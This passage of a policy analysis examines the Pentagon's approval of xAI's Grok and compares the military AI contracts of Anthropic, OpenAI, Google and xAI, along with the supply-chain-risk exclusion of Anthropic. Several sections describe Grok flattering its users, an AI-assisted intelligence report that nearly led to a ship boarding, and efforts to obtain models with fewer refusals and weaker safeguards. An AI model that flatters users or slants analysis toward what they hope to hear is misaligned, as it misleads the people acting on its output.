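3. Delay, and dependence on one supplier, carry greater risks than Grok does.
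4. Elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, and vendors should not.

If all four premises are true, the Pentagon could reasonably accept a model that GSA considered unfit for general federal use. But each premise covers only some of the concerns about Grok.

### Tests for public use

Much of what made Grok notorious matters little on a classified network. An intelligence analyst is unlikely to ask it for sexualised images, but may need a frank answer about explosives. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the Pentagon's disputed request to OpenAI for a model that refuses less. For a buyer that wants fewer refusals, some of the "unsafe compliance" GSA found could count in Grok's favour.

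GSA's other findings are harder to dismiss. A model that flatters its user or absorbs biased data may do more harm in intelligence work than in casual conversation, because a commander could act on its output. This premise fits the NSA's review even less well, because the agency helps protect the government's classified systems and so was probably not judging Grok as a consumer product.

The Pentagon could reply that GSA found the problem in unguarded configurations and that a military installation can add safeguards. A filter can block some dangerous output, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, but it is less effective against flattery. A summary slanted toward what an analyst hoped to hear can look just like a correct one, and a filter would have to check it against the facts to detect the difference.

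Military tests can also rank models differently. NDTV reported that Anthropic's models did worst in Vals AI's targeting experiments. The NSA, however, had singled out Grok, not Claude, over security concerns. This supports the case that the Pentagon should test models on military tasks instead of relying on civilian results, but it doesn't show that Grok would pass those tests.

### The closed network and human review

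A classified network protects best against leaks to the public. The Grok conversations that Warren mentioned could appear in Google's results because they were on the internet, but public search engines cannot reach SIPRNet. A closed network also guards against sudden changes. In an interview republished by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf attributed Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 to an updated *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. xAI could change those instructions overnight in the public version, but someone has to bring a change onto a classified network.

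An air gap does not make a model's answers more accurate, so the premise depends on people catching mistakes. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports, citing the Pentagon, that in spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and that US forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that an analyst appeared to have used a chatbot to help write the report.

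Nobody has publicly named the chatbot, so the incident is not evidence against Grok. It can also support either side. The boarding did not go ahead, which suggests that some check eventually worked, but the false claim got past the analyst and nearly led to a military operation. A model that flatters its users would make this kind of error harder to catch, because reviewers are less likely to question an answer that confirms what they already believe.

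Good review also needs people with time and training. Officials on AI projects told GAO that better access to experts on the Pentagon's guidelines would help them use AI responsibly, KJZZ reported. In the month of the Grok deal, the division that should provide much of that expertise lost its chief and had most of its posts vacant. The network reduces some of the risks, but the Pentagon had little basis for assuming that human review would deal with the rest.

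### Delay and dependence on one supplier

When the Pentagon made its deal with xAI, Claude was the only leading chatbot on the Pentagon's classified networks, and talks with Anthropic were failing. The military depended on Claude for important work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how the military used it in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, and later, through Palantir's Maven system, in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Losing Claude in the middle of a war could put troops at risk.

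Officials still defend the policy on these grounds. When Grok was added to GenAI.mil, one official told Vincent that the department was avoiding dependence on a single vendor and moving "at wartime speed".

The need for a second supplier does not by itself justify choosing xAI, because the Pentagon was also negotiating with OpenAI and Google, whose models it considered as good as Claude. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance" across all the capabilities that matter to the department. The Pentagon also created some of the urgency itself by giving Anthropic until 27 February to accept its terms.

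When the Pentagon reached its deal with xAI, it could not be sure that any other company would sign, although OpenAI signed its classified amendment within days. The week of the xAI deal, Altman was telling OpenAI's staff that he wanted to keep the same guardrails as Anthropic, and employees at Google and OpenAI were petitioning their companies to hold the same red lines. Grok may have been a weaker model, but xAI may have been the only willing supplier at the time.

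Later events suggest that the Pentagon could have signed with xAI in February and still spent months testing Grok before relying on it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. The Pentagon was still testing replacements in June. The risk of depending on one supplier is a strong reason to sign a contract early, but a much weaker reason to use the model in operations before fixing known faults.

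### Decisions by elected officials

Michael said on CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that a supplier that refuses such work is a risk to a department whose other suppliers build weapons. Many people who disagree with his treatment of Anthropic could accept the principle that the government should set military policy. Voters have more control over the policy that way, because they can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

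The principle does little to answer the warnings about Grok, because it concerns who sets the limits on a working product. GSA and the NSA questioned whether Grok was safe enough to use, and one of the warnings was that it flatters its users. Both agencies are part of the government, so these warnings were not a vendor's attempt to overrule the Pentagon.

The Pentagon could respond that agency experts are not elected either, and that senior officials must be free to overrule them. That is reasonable, and risk acceptance depends on it, but those officials need accurate information about the risk, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. Wiles appears to have settled GSA's concerns by accepting an assurance from xAI, the company with the most to gain. If that was the main check, xAI had considerable influence over the outcome.

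Hegseth and Wiles are appointees, and Congress can hold them to account. Warren, who sits on the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon, asked for the agreement, the test results and the fixes. Without a public answer, voters cannot tell whether officials ignored the warnings or weighed them and accepted the risk.

An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation also raises a legal objection. It argues that under federal guidance, agencies should suspend an AI system when new evidence reveals risks they cannot adequately reduce, and that Grok's sexualised images of minors met that test. The argument is stronger for civilian agencies than for classified military systems, which have their own AI rules.

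### What explains the decision

xAI's acceptance of any lawful use is the best-supported explanation. It agreed to the term that Anthropic had refused, in the same month that those talks broke down. The deal gave the Pentagon an alternative, and probably some bargaining power, even if Grok could not immediately replace Claude.

Politics may also have played a part. Some senior White House officials saw Anthropic as too progressive because of its views on AI safety and its links to large Democratic donors, according to The Insider. Grok's looser restrictions and Musk's position on free speech made the model more attractive to the Pentagon. Unnamed sources gave this account of the motives, but it would help explain why officials chose a model that many military users considered less reliable.

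J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen went further in its *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, blaming "political favoritism for Elon Musk". xAI's late addition to the 2025 awards fits that explanation but does not prove it. Some evidence also counts against it. GSA's approval of Grok seemed to stall after Musk and President Trump quarrelled publicly in 2025, although the antisemitic posts in the same period could equally have caused the delay.

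Musk now helps lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel on future technology. Hegseth created the panel on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). That was seven months after the Grok deal, so the panel cannot have caused the deal.

### What would justify it

The Pentagon's motives do not settle whether the approval was sound. Officials who favoured Musk could still have chosen a model that worked well, and officials who cared only about the troops could have chosen a dangerous one. Four kinds of evidence would help to justify the approval:

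- results from testing the installed version of Grok on the tasks that staff will give it, including tests for flattery and planted data
- a record of how xAI or the Pentagon dealt with each problem that the NSA, GSA and Johnson's team had raised
- a named official's written acceptance of the remaining risks
- limits on use that match the test results, with someone responsible for watching the system afterwards

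On the public evidence, the case for approving Grok is strongest for war games. Officials have found it good at playing an enemy, and people can correct its mistakes before anyone acts on them. The reported approval also covers intelligence analysis and battlefield operations, where a flattering or manipulated answer could contribute to a real attack. For those uses, the Pentagon has published no test results or fixes that address the safety warnings, though it may have some or all of this evidence in classified files.

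## What each developer's contract allows and forbids

xAI accepted the term "any lawful use", which makes the law the main limit on what the Pentagon may do with a model. Anthropic refused it. OpenAI and Google accepted similar wording, but each also agreed some limits with the Pentagon. Only OpenAI has published parts of its agreement for classified networks. For the other three, the evidence comes from press reports, statements by companies and officials, and the redacted contract papers that The Intercept obtained.

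### Four ways to limit use

An AI contract can limit what a customer does in four main ways:

- **A binding prohibition** forbids a use. Under OpenAI's amended agreement, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans.
- **A statement that a use is "not intended"** records what the two sides expect. Google's agreement reportedly has this wording for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It could help a court interpret the contract, but it creates a weaker duty than "shall not", if it creates one at all.
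- **A reference to existing law** repeats a limit that already binds the Pentagon. OpenAI's agreement requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The Pentagon had to obey the amendment anyway, but the reference may make a breach of the law a breach of contract too.
- **A safeguard that the developer controls** restricts the model itself. OpenAI runs its own classifiers, the programs that check requests and answers.

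Suppose an analyst asks a model to use phone location data from a commercial seller to list the Americans who attended a protest. If the contract prohibited such surveillance, the Pentagon would be in breach, but the model might still answer. If the contract only described surveillance as "not intended", the Pentagon could argue that it had never promised to avoid it. If the contract referred to existing law instead, the Pentagon would be in breach only if the search was illegal. A classifier could block the request immediately, but it could also fail to detect the request.

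### Enforcement on a classified network

A developer can enforce a contract only if it learns of a breach. On a public service, it can search its records for misuse and close accounts. On classified networks such as SIPRNet and JWICS, the records stay inside the network, and only people with clearance and permission can read them. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike that hit an Iranian school, he said he did not know.

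A developer that discovered a breach could complain, stop its service or sue. Its evidence would probably be classified, and an employee who made it public could face prosecution. Americans whom the military had monitored would generally have no right to sue under a contract they had not signed. They might have a claim under surveillance law, but they would first have to learn of the monitoring.

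More people can enforce a contract term that refers to existing law. Military lawyers, inspectors general, courts and Congress can act on illegal conduct without the developer's help, and some of them can see classified records, but they still need information. In July 2026, Warren complained to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given no details of its May agreements except that they allowed "lawful operational use", despite earlier requests from Congress.

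A classifier works even if nobody reports a breach, but someone has to maintain and update it inside the network. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires government approval for major changes, so a developer that wanted to block a new kind of request might need permission from the customer making those requests.

### Anthropic

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published the limits in their original agreement. Warren wrote in a letter that the Pentagon had accepted limits against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and was trying in court to eliminate them. She cited a New York Times article, so her letter is second-hand evidence. The passages that The Intercept quotes from the 2025 papers don't include these limits. They may be in a passage that the Pentagon redacted, or in a usage policy that the agreement incorporated.

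Anthropic wanted the follow-up agreement for classified networks to explicitly prohibit domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic says the Pentagon refused to include these prohibitions, and the company didn't sign. The US government says it offered Anthropic the same terms as its competitors, according to ITZine's *OpenAI согласовало использование своих ИИ‑моделей в сети Пентагона*, a Russian news article. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic was offered OpenAI's terms and found them too weak.

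Anthropic's red lines allowed a great deal of military work. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". This use would not necessarily have crossed either red line, because a weapon is not fully autonomous if a person approves each target.

Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has described much broader restrictions, including a ban on battlefield management. His account is hard to reconcile with Claude's reported use in Iran, unless the military was using it under different terms through Palantir or ignoring the terms it had. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the contract.

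### OpenAI

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the fullest public text of any of these agreements. OpenAI posted it on 28 February, the day after signing, and chose which extracts to include. Outsiders cannot check what else the agreement contains because the Pentagon blacked out whole sections of the copy it released to The Intercept.

OpenAI listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems that score citizens. The contract language it published is more detailed. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Several limits follow:

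- The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- It will not take over other high-stakes decisions that a person must approve under the same rules.
- AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through testing under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The contract cites the edition of 25 January 2023.
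- Intelligence staff who handle private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, an executive order and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose.
- The system will not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".
- The military may use it for domestic law enforcement only as far as the law allows, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police.

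These clauses are narrower than OpenAI's red lines. The company's red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where an existing rule requires human control. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) again described the contractual restriction as "no use", and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated that in late November. The published clause does not fully support OpenAI's description.

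**The March amendment.** Critics noticed the gaps within days. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make lawful surveillance possible. On 2 March OpenAI announced two more clauses. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

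The amendment improves the contract by replacing a reference to existing law with something close to a prohibition. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. OpenAI did not quote a contract clause for this promise.

The promise also applies to only one agreement. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command, which was active when the company announced the amendment. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but the same officer has traditionally led both it and the NSA. The contract does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, but it does mean that the terms of one agreement may not be the only ones under which the Pentagon uses OpenAI's products.

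**Safeguards and staff.** OpenAI regards its contract as only one layer of protection. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its *safety stack* (the classifiers and other safeguards around the model) and has not given the Pentagon models without safety training. It says it runs the models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those aboard drones). It also says it has engineers with security clearances to help the government, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

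OpenAI expects these arrangements to let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. If its classifiers work on the classified network and its staff can read the results, it has a much better chance of catching misuse than a developer that relies on a usage policy. But the contract papers describe the engineers' job as helping government employees install and use the system, which is different from inspecting how those employees use it. The redacted section on "System Oversight" may give OpenAI inspection rights.

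OpenAI also claimed that, as with any contract, it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. It did not publish a termination clause, and this right would not cover Pentagon uses of the model that the company disliked but the contract allowed.

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its work with governments, which also cover its existing work with the Pentagon. They are more flexible on weapons than the February red line. They do not require a person to approve each action a weapon takes, provided that people make informed decisions about the conditions for its use, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" of targeting systems but does not rule them out.

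Under these principles, OpenAI could support a drone that chooses its own targets within an area and time limit set by an officer. The February red line, read literally, forbids this. OpenAI calls the principles and the red line consistent, which suggests that it interprets the red line as a ban on weapons without "appropriate" human judgement. In February it claimed that it could verify compliance independently, but it now concedes that its visibility may be limited in "highly sensitive environments".

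### Google

Google amended its existing agreement in April 2026 to put Gemini on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware. The news site The Information reported the terms. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes its account to an anonymous source at Google and says the full details are classified.

The Pentagon may reportedly use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main limit. The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, which here includes choosing targets. The sentence ends with a condition, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

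The wording of this limit is weak. Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" or "will not" to create a duty, while "should not" can be read as advice. The sentence is also ambiguous about surveillance. If the words on human oversight apply to both uses, the Pentagon could carry out mass domestic surveillance as long as someone supervised it. Google's statement, quoted by 9to5Google, has nearly the same wording and the same ambiguity.

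Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This could be reasonable, for instance if a filter kept blocking a medic's questions about chemical burns. But OpenAI says it has the final decision on its own safeguards, and Google apparently does not.

Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked. In 2018, a similar protest led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. This time the company's leaders kept the agreement, according to Fortune (May 2026).

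Google can still limit military use without a contract clause by declining to build a particular product. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. The withdrawal does not affect what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

### xAI

xAI's terms are the least known of the four. None of its February 2026 agreement for classified systems is public. Fortune includes xAI among the companies that accept "any lawful purpose". ITZine describes its deal as similar to OpenAI's, and quotes Jeremy Lewin, a US official responsible for foreign aid, as saying that the Pentagon's contracts refer to existing legal authorities and include "mutually agreed" safety mechanisms.

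Lewin's remark does not rule out safeguards in xAI's contract, but nobody has described any, and the company does not appear to have announced any red lines for military use. Warren asked Hegseth how xAI's February terms differed from those of the companies in the May announcement.

### The terms compared

The label at the start of each entry shows what kind of evidence supports it. In the entries on OpenAI's permitted uses and limits, "Contract text" means the extracts that OpenAI published. In the entries on staff and on Anthropic's permitted use, it means the papers that The Intercept obtained.

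| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Contract text: 2025 prototypes for logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and other work; no direct agreement for classified networks | Contract text: "all lawful purposes", subject to the limits below | Press report: "any lawful government purpose" | Press report: "any lawful purpose" |
| Surveillance | Company statement: wanted a contractual ban on domestic surveillance | Contract text: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercial data | Press report: "not intended" without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
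| Autonomous weapons | Company statement: wanted a contractual ban | Contract text: no independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Press report: "not intended" without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
| Control of safeguards | Not public | Company statement: OpenAI has full discretion | Press report: Google helps adjust them at the government's request | Not public |
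| Developer's staff on site | Contract text: engineers and policy experts take part in exercises with the Pentagon | Contract text: engineers can work at combatant commands | Contract text: as for Anthropic | Contract text: as for Anthropic |
| Updates | Not public | Company statement: OpenAI runs and updates its classifiers | Not public | Not public |
| Right to stop service | Not public | Company statement: can terminate if the government breaks the terms | Press report: no veto over lawful operations; any right to terminate is not public | Not public |

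OpenAI has the strongest documented limits of the companies now on classified networks, partly because it has published more than the others. It claimed, "based on what we know", that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's original one, but outsiders cannot compare the two agreements.

### The other companies in the May 2026 agreements

For NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, the War Department published only one term, "lawful operational use". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) quotes the announcement's purposes, which are to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". These phrases describe help for human decision-makers, but they do not forbid other uses.

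Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. She set a deadline of 20 July, and no answer appears to be public. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, argues more broadly that even basic information about the military AI systems the Pentagon adopts is missing.

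The omission matters most for companies that host other companies' models. If the Pentagon runs an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud, it is unclear whether OpenAI's agreement, Microsoft's or both would govern its use. Reflection presents a different problem because, according to DW, it makes open-source models, which anyone can copy and modify. Once the Pentagon had such a model on its own computers, Reflection could not easily shut it off or stop the Pentagon from changing its safeguards.

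### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published part of a Pentagon document that lists what OpenAI was to deliver. One item is testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. The document defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It does not give a target rate or describe the requests the models should accept.

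The document is a version of contract modification P00003, whose status OpenAI and the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and took it out of the final agreement after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after reporters contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Michael, suggested it might be a draft but said he was unsure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. The lawyer later said the correct version would follow but gave no date.

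There is good evidence both for and against the released document being the version OpenAI signed. The Pentagon released it in response to a request for executed contracts only, and OpenAI did sign some version of P00003. But lawyers can easily send the wrong file from a long negotiation, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough to damage the company badly if the signed text contradicts it.

The Pentagon's last statement is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with the company. That would still be true if a later contract had replaced one that contained it. Redactions hide the corresponding section of the 27 February amendment.

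No corrected version of P00003 appears to have become public since. The evidence therefore shows, and OpenAI confirms, that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but it does not show that OpenAI agreed.

It is also unclear how much the phrase would have changed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have a narrower meaning, since a model with a minimal refusal rate could still refuse to help with an unlawful attack. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for airstrikes, while OpenAI's July principles allow some targeting work. If OpenAI supplies a model for such work, that model must refuse less than the public version, whatever the signed contract contains.

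### Buying data about Americans

Companies collect information on people's movements, purchases and internet searches, often through phone apps, and sell it to data brokers, who resell it. The military buys some of this data. Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires "vast commercial datasets" that include personal information about American citizens.

**What the law permits.** The Fourth Amendment usually requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's private records. Agencies have argued that they do not need one to buy data that is on sale to other customers. The purchase may therefore be legal, but the legality of analysing such data on a large scale is "murky", according to a March article in Fortune (2026). A team of analysts might take weeks to work out one person's habits from millions of location records, whereas an AI model could help do it for thousands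 of people.

An "any lawful use" clause alone sets no limits beyond the law, so if xAI's agreement has no further limits, the Pentagon could use Grok for any legal analysis of the data. Google's "not intended" clause applies only to mass surveillance, and the Pentagon could argue that human oversight makes even mass surveillance acceptable. Anthropic wanted a contractual ban on domestic surveillance, but without its proposed wording, it is unclear exactly which searches the ban would have covered.

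OpenAI's original clause on "unconstrained monitoring" left a large gap because almost any internal rule could count as a constraint. The March amendment covers commercial data explicitly but forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Suppose the Pentagon buys the location records of 500,000 phones to find foreign arms smugglers, and 40,000 of the phones belong to Americans. An analyst who asks OpenAI's model to search for the smugglers is not deliberately tracking those Americans, even though the model processes their records. The amendment would probably forbid the analyst from then asking the model where one of those Americans sleeps.

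Warren asked the Pentagon whether the May agreements allow this kind of incidental surveillance. OpenAI's agreement probably allows it, at least in the first part of the example.

If Congress required a warrant to buy commercial data, buying it without one would no longer be a lawful use under any of the contracts, and none would need amending. If Congress or the courts gave the military more freedom, the Pentagon could immediately do more with Grok and Gemini. OpenAI's prohibition should remain in force because it names commercial data specifically. But it begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon might argue that looser laws narrow the prohibition.

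### A weapon that selects its own targets

A drone could patrol a stretch of coast for six hours and attack any enemy missile launchers it identifies. An officer would set the area, the time and the type of target, but nobody would approve the individual strikes.

No US law prohibits a drone that can attack without a person approving each attack, as Warren noted, citing the Congressional Research Service. The law of armed conflict still applies, so the drone must not attack civilians. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not define this as a person's approval of each attack. If the drone passes its tests and the reviews by senior officials, the Pentagon is allowed to deploy it.

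OpenAI's clause applies only where law, regulation or policy "requires human control". The Pentagon could argue that its directive requires human *judgement*, which the officer has already exercised by setting the drone's area and target type. The contract would then permit the drone, and OpenAI would have to rely on its other safeguards, especially its refusal to install models on devices in the field.

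The cloud restriction is a substantial obstacle to autonomous weapons, because a drone that loses its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. OpenAI's stronger claim, that a fully autonomous weapon would require a model on the device, is less certain, because a drone with a reliable link could receive its targets from a model in the cloud. However, today's general-purpose models are reportedly too slow to guide drones in real time.

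Google's clause improves on OpenAI's by specifically mentioning target selection, but it allows it under "appropriate" human oversight, a standard very close to the Pentagon's own. xAI's terms on weapons are unknown. Anthropic's red line on fully autonomous weapons would probably have excluded this drone even after the Pentagon approved it.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, could change soon, because Trump ordered an update in June 2026. OpenAI claims that its models would still have to meet the current standards if the government relaxed them, because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), who run a legal services company, examine that claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They highlight the contract's permission to use the system for all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable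 law".

The published text only partly supports OpenAI. It dates the directive in the sentence about testing, but the sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. Lawyers could read that as the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the model. Under that reading, if a new directive removed a requirement for human control, the limit in the contract would disappear too. The unpublished part of the agreement may contain a definition that settles the point. Google's reported clause doesn't mention a directive, so a new one could change what the Pentagon considers "appropriate" without any change to the contract.

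### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that a vendor should not decide military operations. Commanders answer to elected leaders, and they know the intelligence and legal advice behind an order, which a company usually does not. Different limits for each model would also be hard to manage. An officer who switched from Gemini to ChatGPT during a crisis would have to know which questions each company allowed, and a mistake could delay a rescue or an attack.

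Some opponents of this argument accept part of it. In its July principles, OpenAI rejected the idea that "a small group of private actors" should decide how governments use AI. Khlaaf, who opposes the Pentagon's policy, told The Intercept that it was worrying to give private corporations a say in decisions about warfare that belong to the state. Her objection applies to both the companies' guardrails and their targeting products.

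However, a company does not gain control of the military by declining to supply a service for one purpose, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor, build its own system or do the work without AI. The argument is stronger when there is only one supplier, as there was on the classified networks until early 2026, because that supplier's limits then affect what the military can do at all.

The developers argue that the law lags behind the technology. Amodei has said it has "not yet caught up" with AI's capabilities, Fortune reported. Surveillance is the best example, because Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes when the cost of paying analysts limited how many people the government could watch. If AI removes that limit, surveillance that was legal but impractical becomes easy, and a contract that allows "any lawful use" permits it before Congress has considered it.

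Anthropic also has a technical argument against using today's models in autonomous weapons, because it considers them too unreliable. An aircraft manufacturer might similarly warn against flying a plane above a certain speed. A buyer can test the plane and disagree, but the manufacturer can reasonably refuse to supply it for use at that speed. Anthropic's argument would no longer apply if tests showed that the models had become reliable, but better models would make the surveillance problem worse.

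Nobody elected the developers either, and they can change their minds about what to ban, which weakens their case. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance technology a year later, as The Intercept pointed out.

Legislation would resolve both objections, because it would bind every supplier and the Pentagon could not negotiate it away. OpenAI supports new laws on the riskiest military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Congress could, for example, forbid the military from analysing commercial data about Americans without a warrant, whether it used ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini.

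## Excluding a vendor as a supply chain risk

When the Pentagon and a vendor cannot agree on terms, the Pentagon can buy from someone else. In March 2026, Hegseth went further and formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which let him remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the military. He relied on two laws, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court, and it won one case and lost the other.

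### The two laws

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that suppliers in a global technology industry could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. Judge Rita Lin describes the law's history and requirements in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it "or otherwise subvert" it, to spy on or degrade it.

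Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to the National Law Review, its definition of supply chain risk covers "any person" who might sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add a function to it, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. A chip maker that hid a transmitter in a radio for a foreign spy agency would be a risk under both laws. A supplier that limits its own product openly and in good faith would be a risk under only one of them.

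| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products that an agency or its contractors use |
| Findings the Secretary must make | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
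| Supplier's chance to respond | None required in advance | Normally in advance; afterwards in urgent cases |
| Court that hears a challenge | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials, put the findings in writing and notify committees of Congress. The notice must describe the less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

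Under section 4713, an agency normally tells the supplier what it plans to do and considers the reply before deciding. If the head of the agency finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can exclude the supplier first and hear its objections later. Hegseth used this urgent procedure against Anthropic. A supplier has 60 days from the notice to ask the D.C. Circuit for review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

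### How far an exclusion reaches into contractors' work

Neither designation bans defence contractors from all use of Claude. The Justice Department told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. It said contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The legal summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists these statements.

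The section 4713 designation is broader. It takes effect through a standard clause in federal contracts, which bars contractors from supplying or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

Suppose a company builds radars for the Pentagon and for airlines. Its engineers use Claude to write the military radar's software, its sales staff use it to answer airlines' questions, and its accountants use it for payroll. According to the Justice Department, the section 3252 designation forbids none of this. The section 4713 clause forbids the engineers' use but allows the sales staff's. Whether the clause covers the accountants' use is unclear, because payroll supports the military contract only indirectly. The National Law Review raises the same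 question about personnel and accounting tools, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the answer to depend on the facts of each case.

### From negotiation to removal

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not regard those terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received authorization for Impact Levels 4 and 5.

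Lin traces the dispute to talks in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two red lines. The Intercept linked the breakdown to a planned agreement for classified networks, so the two sides may have been negotiating both deployments at once.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March. Amodei defended the red lines by citing Claude's unreliability and gaps in surveillance law, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

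On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would mean treating Claude as a danger to the military. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

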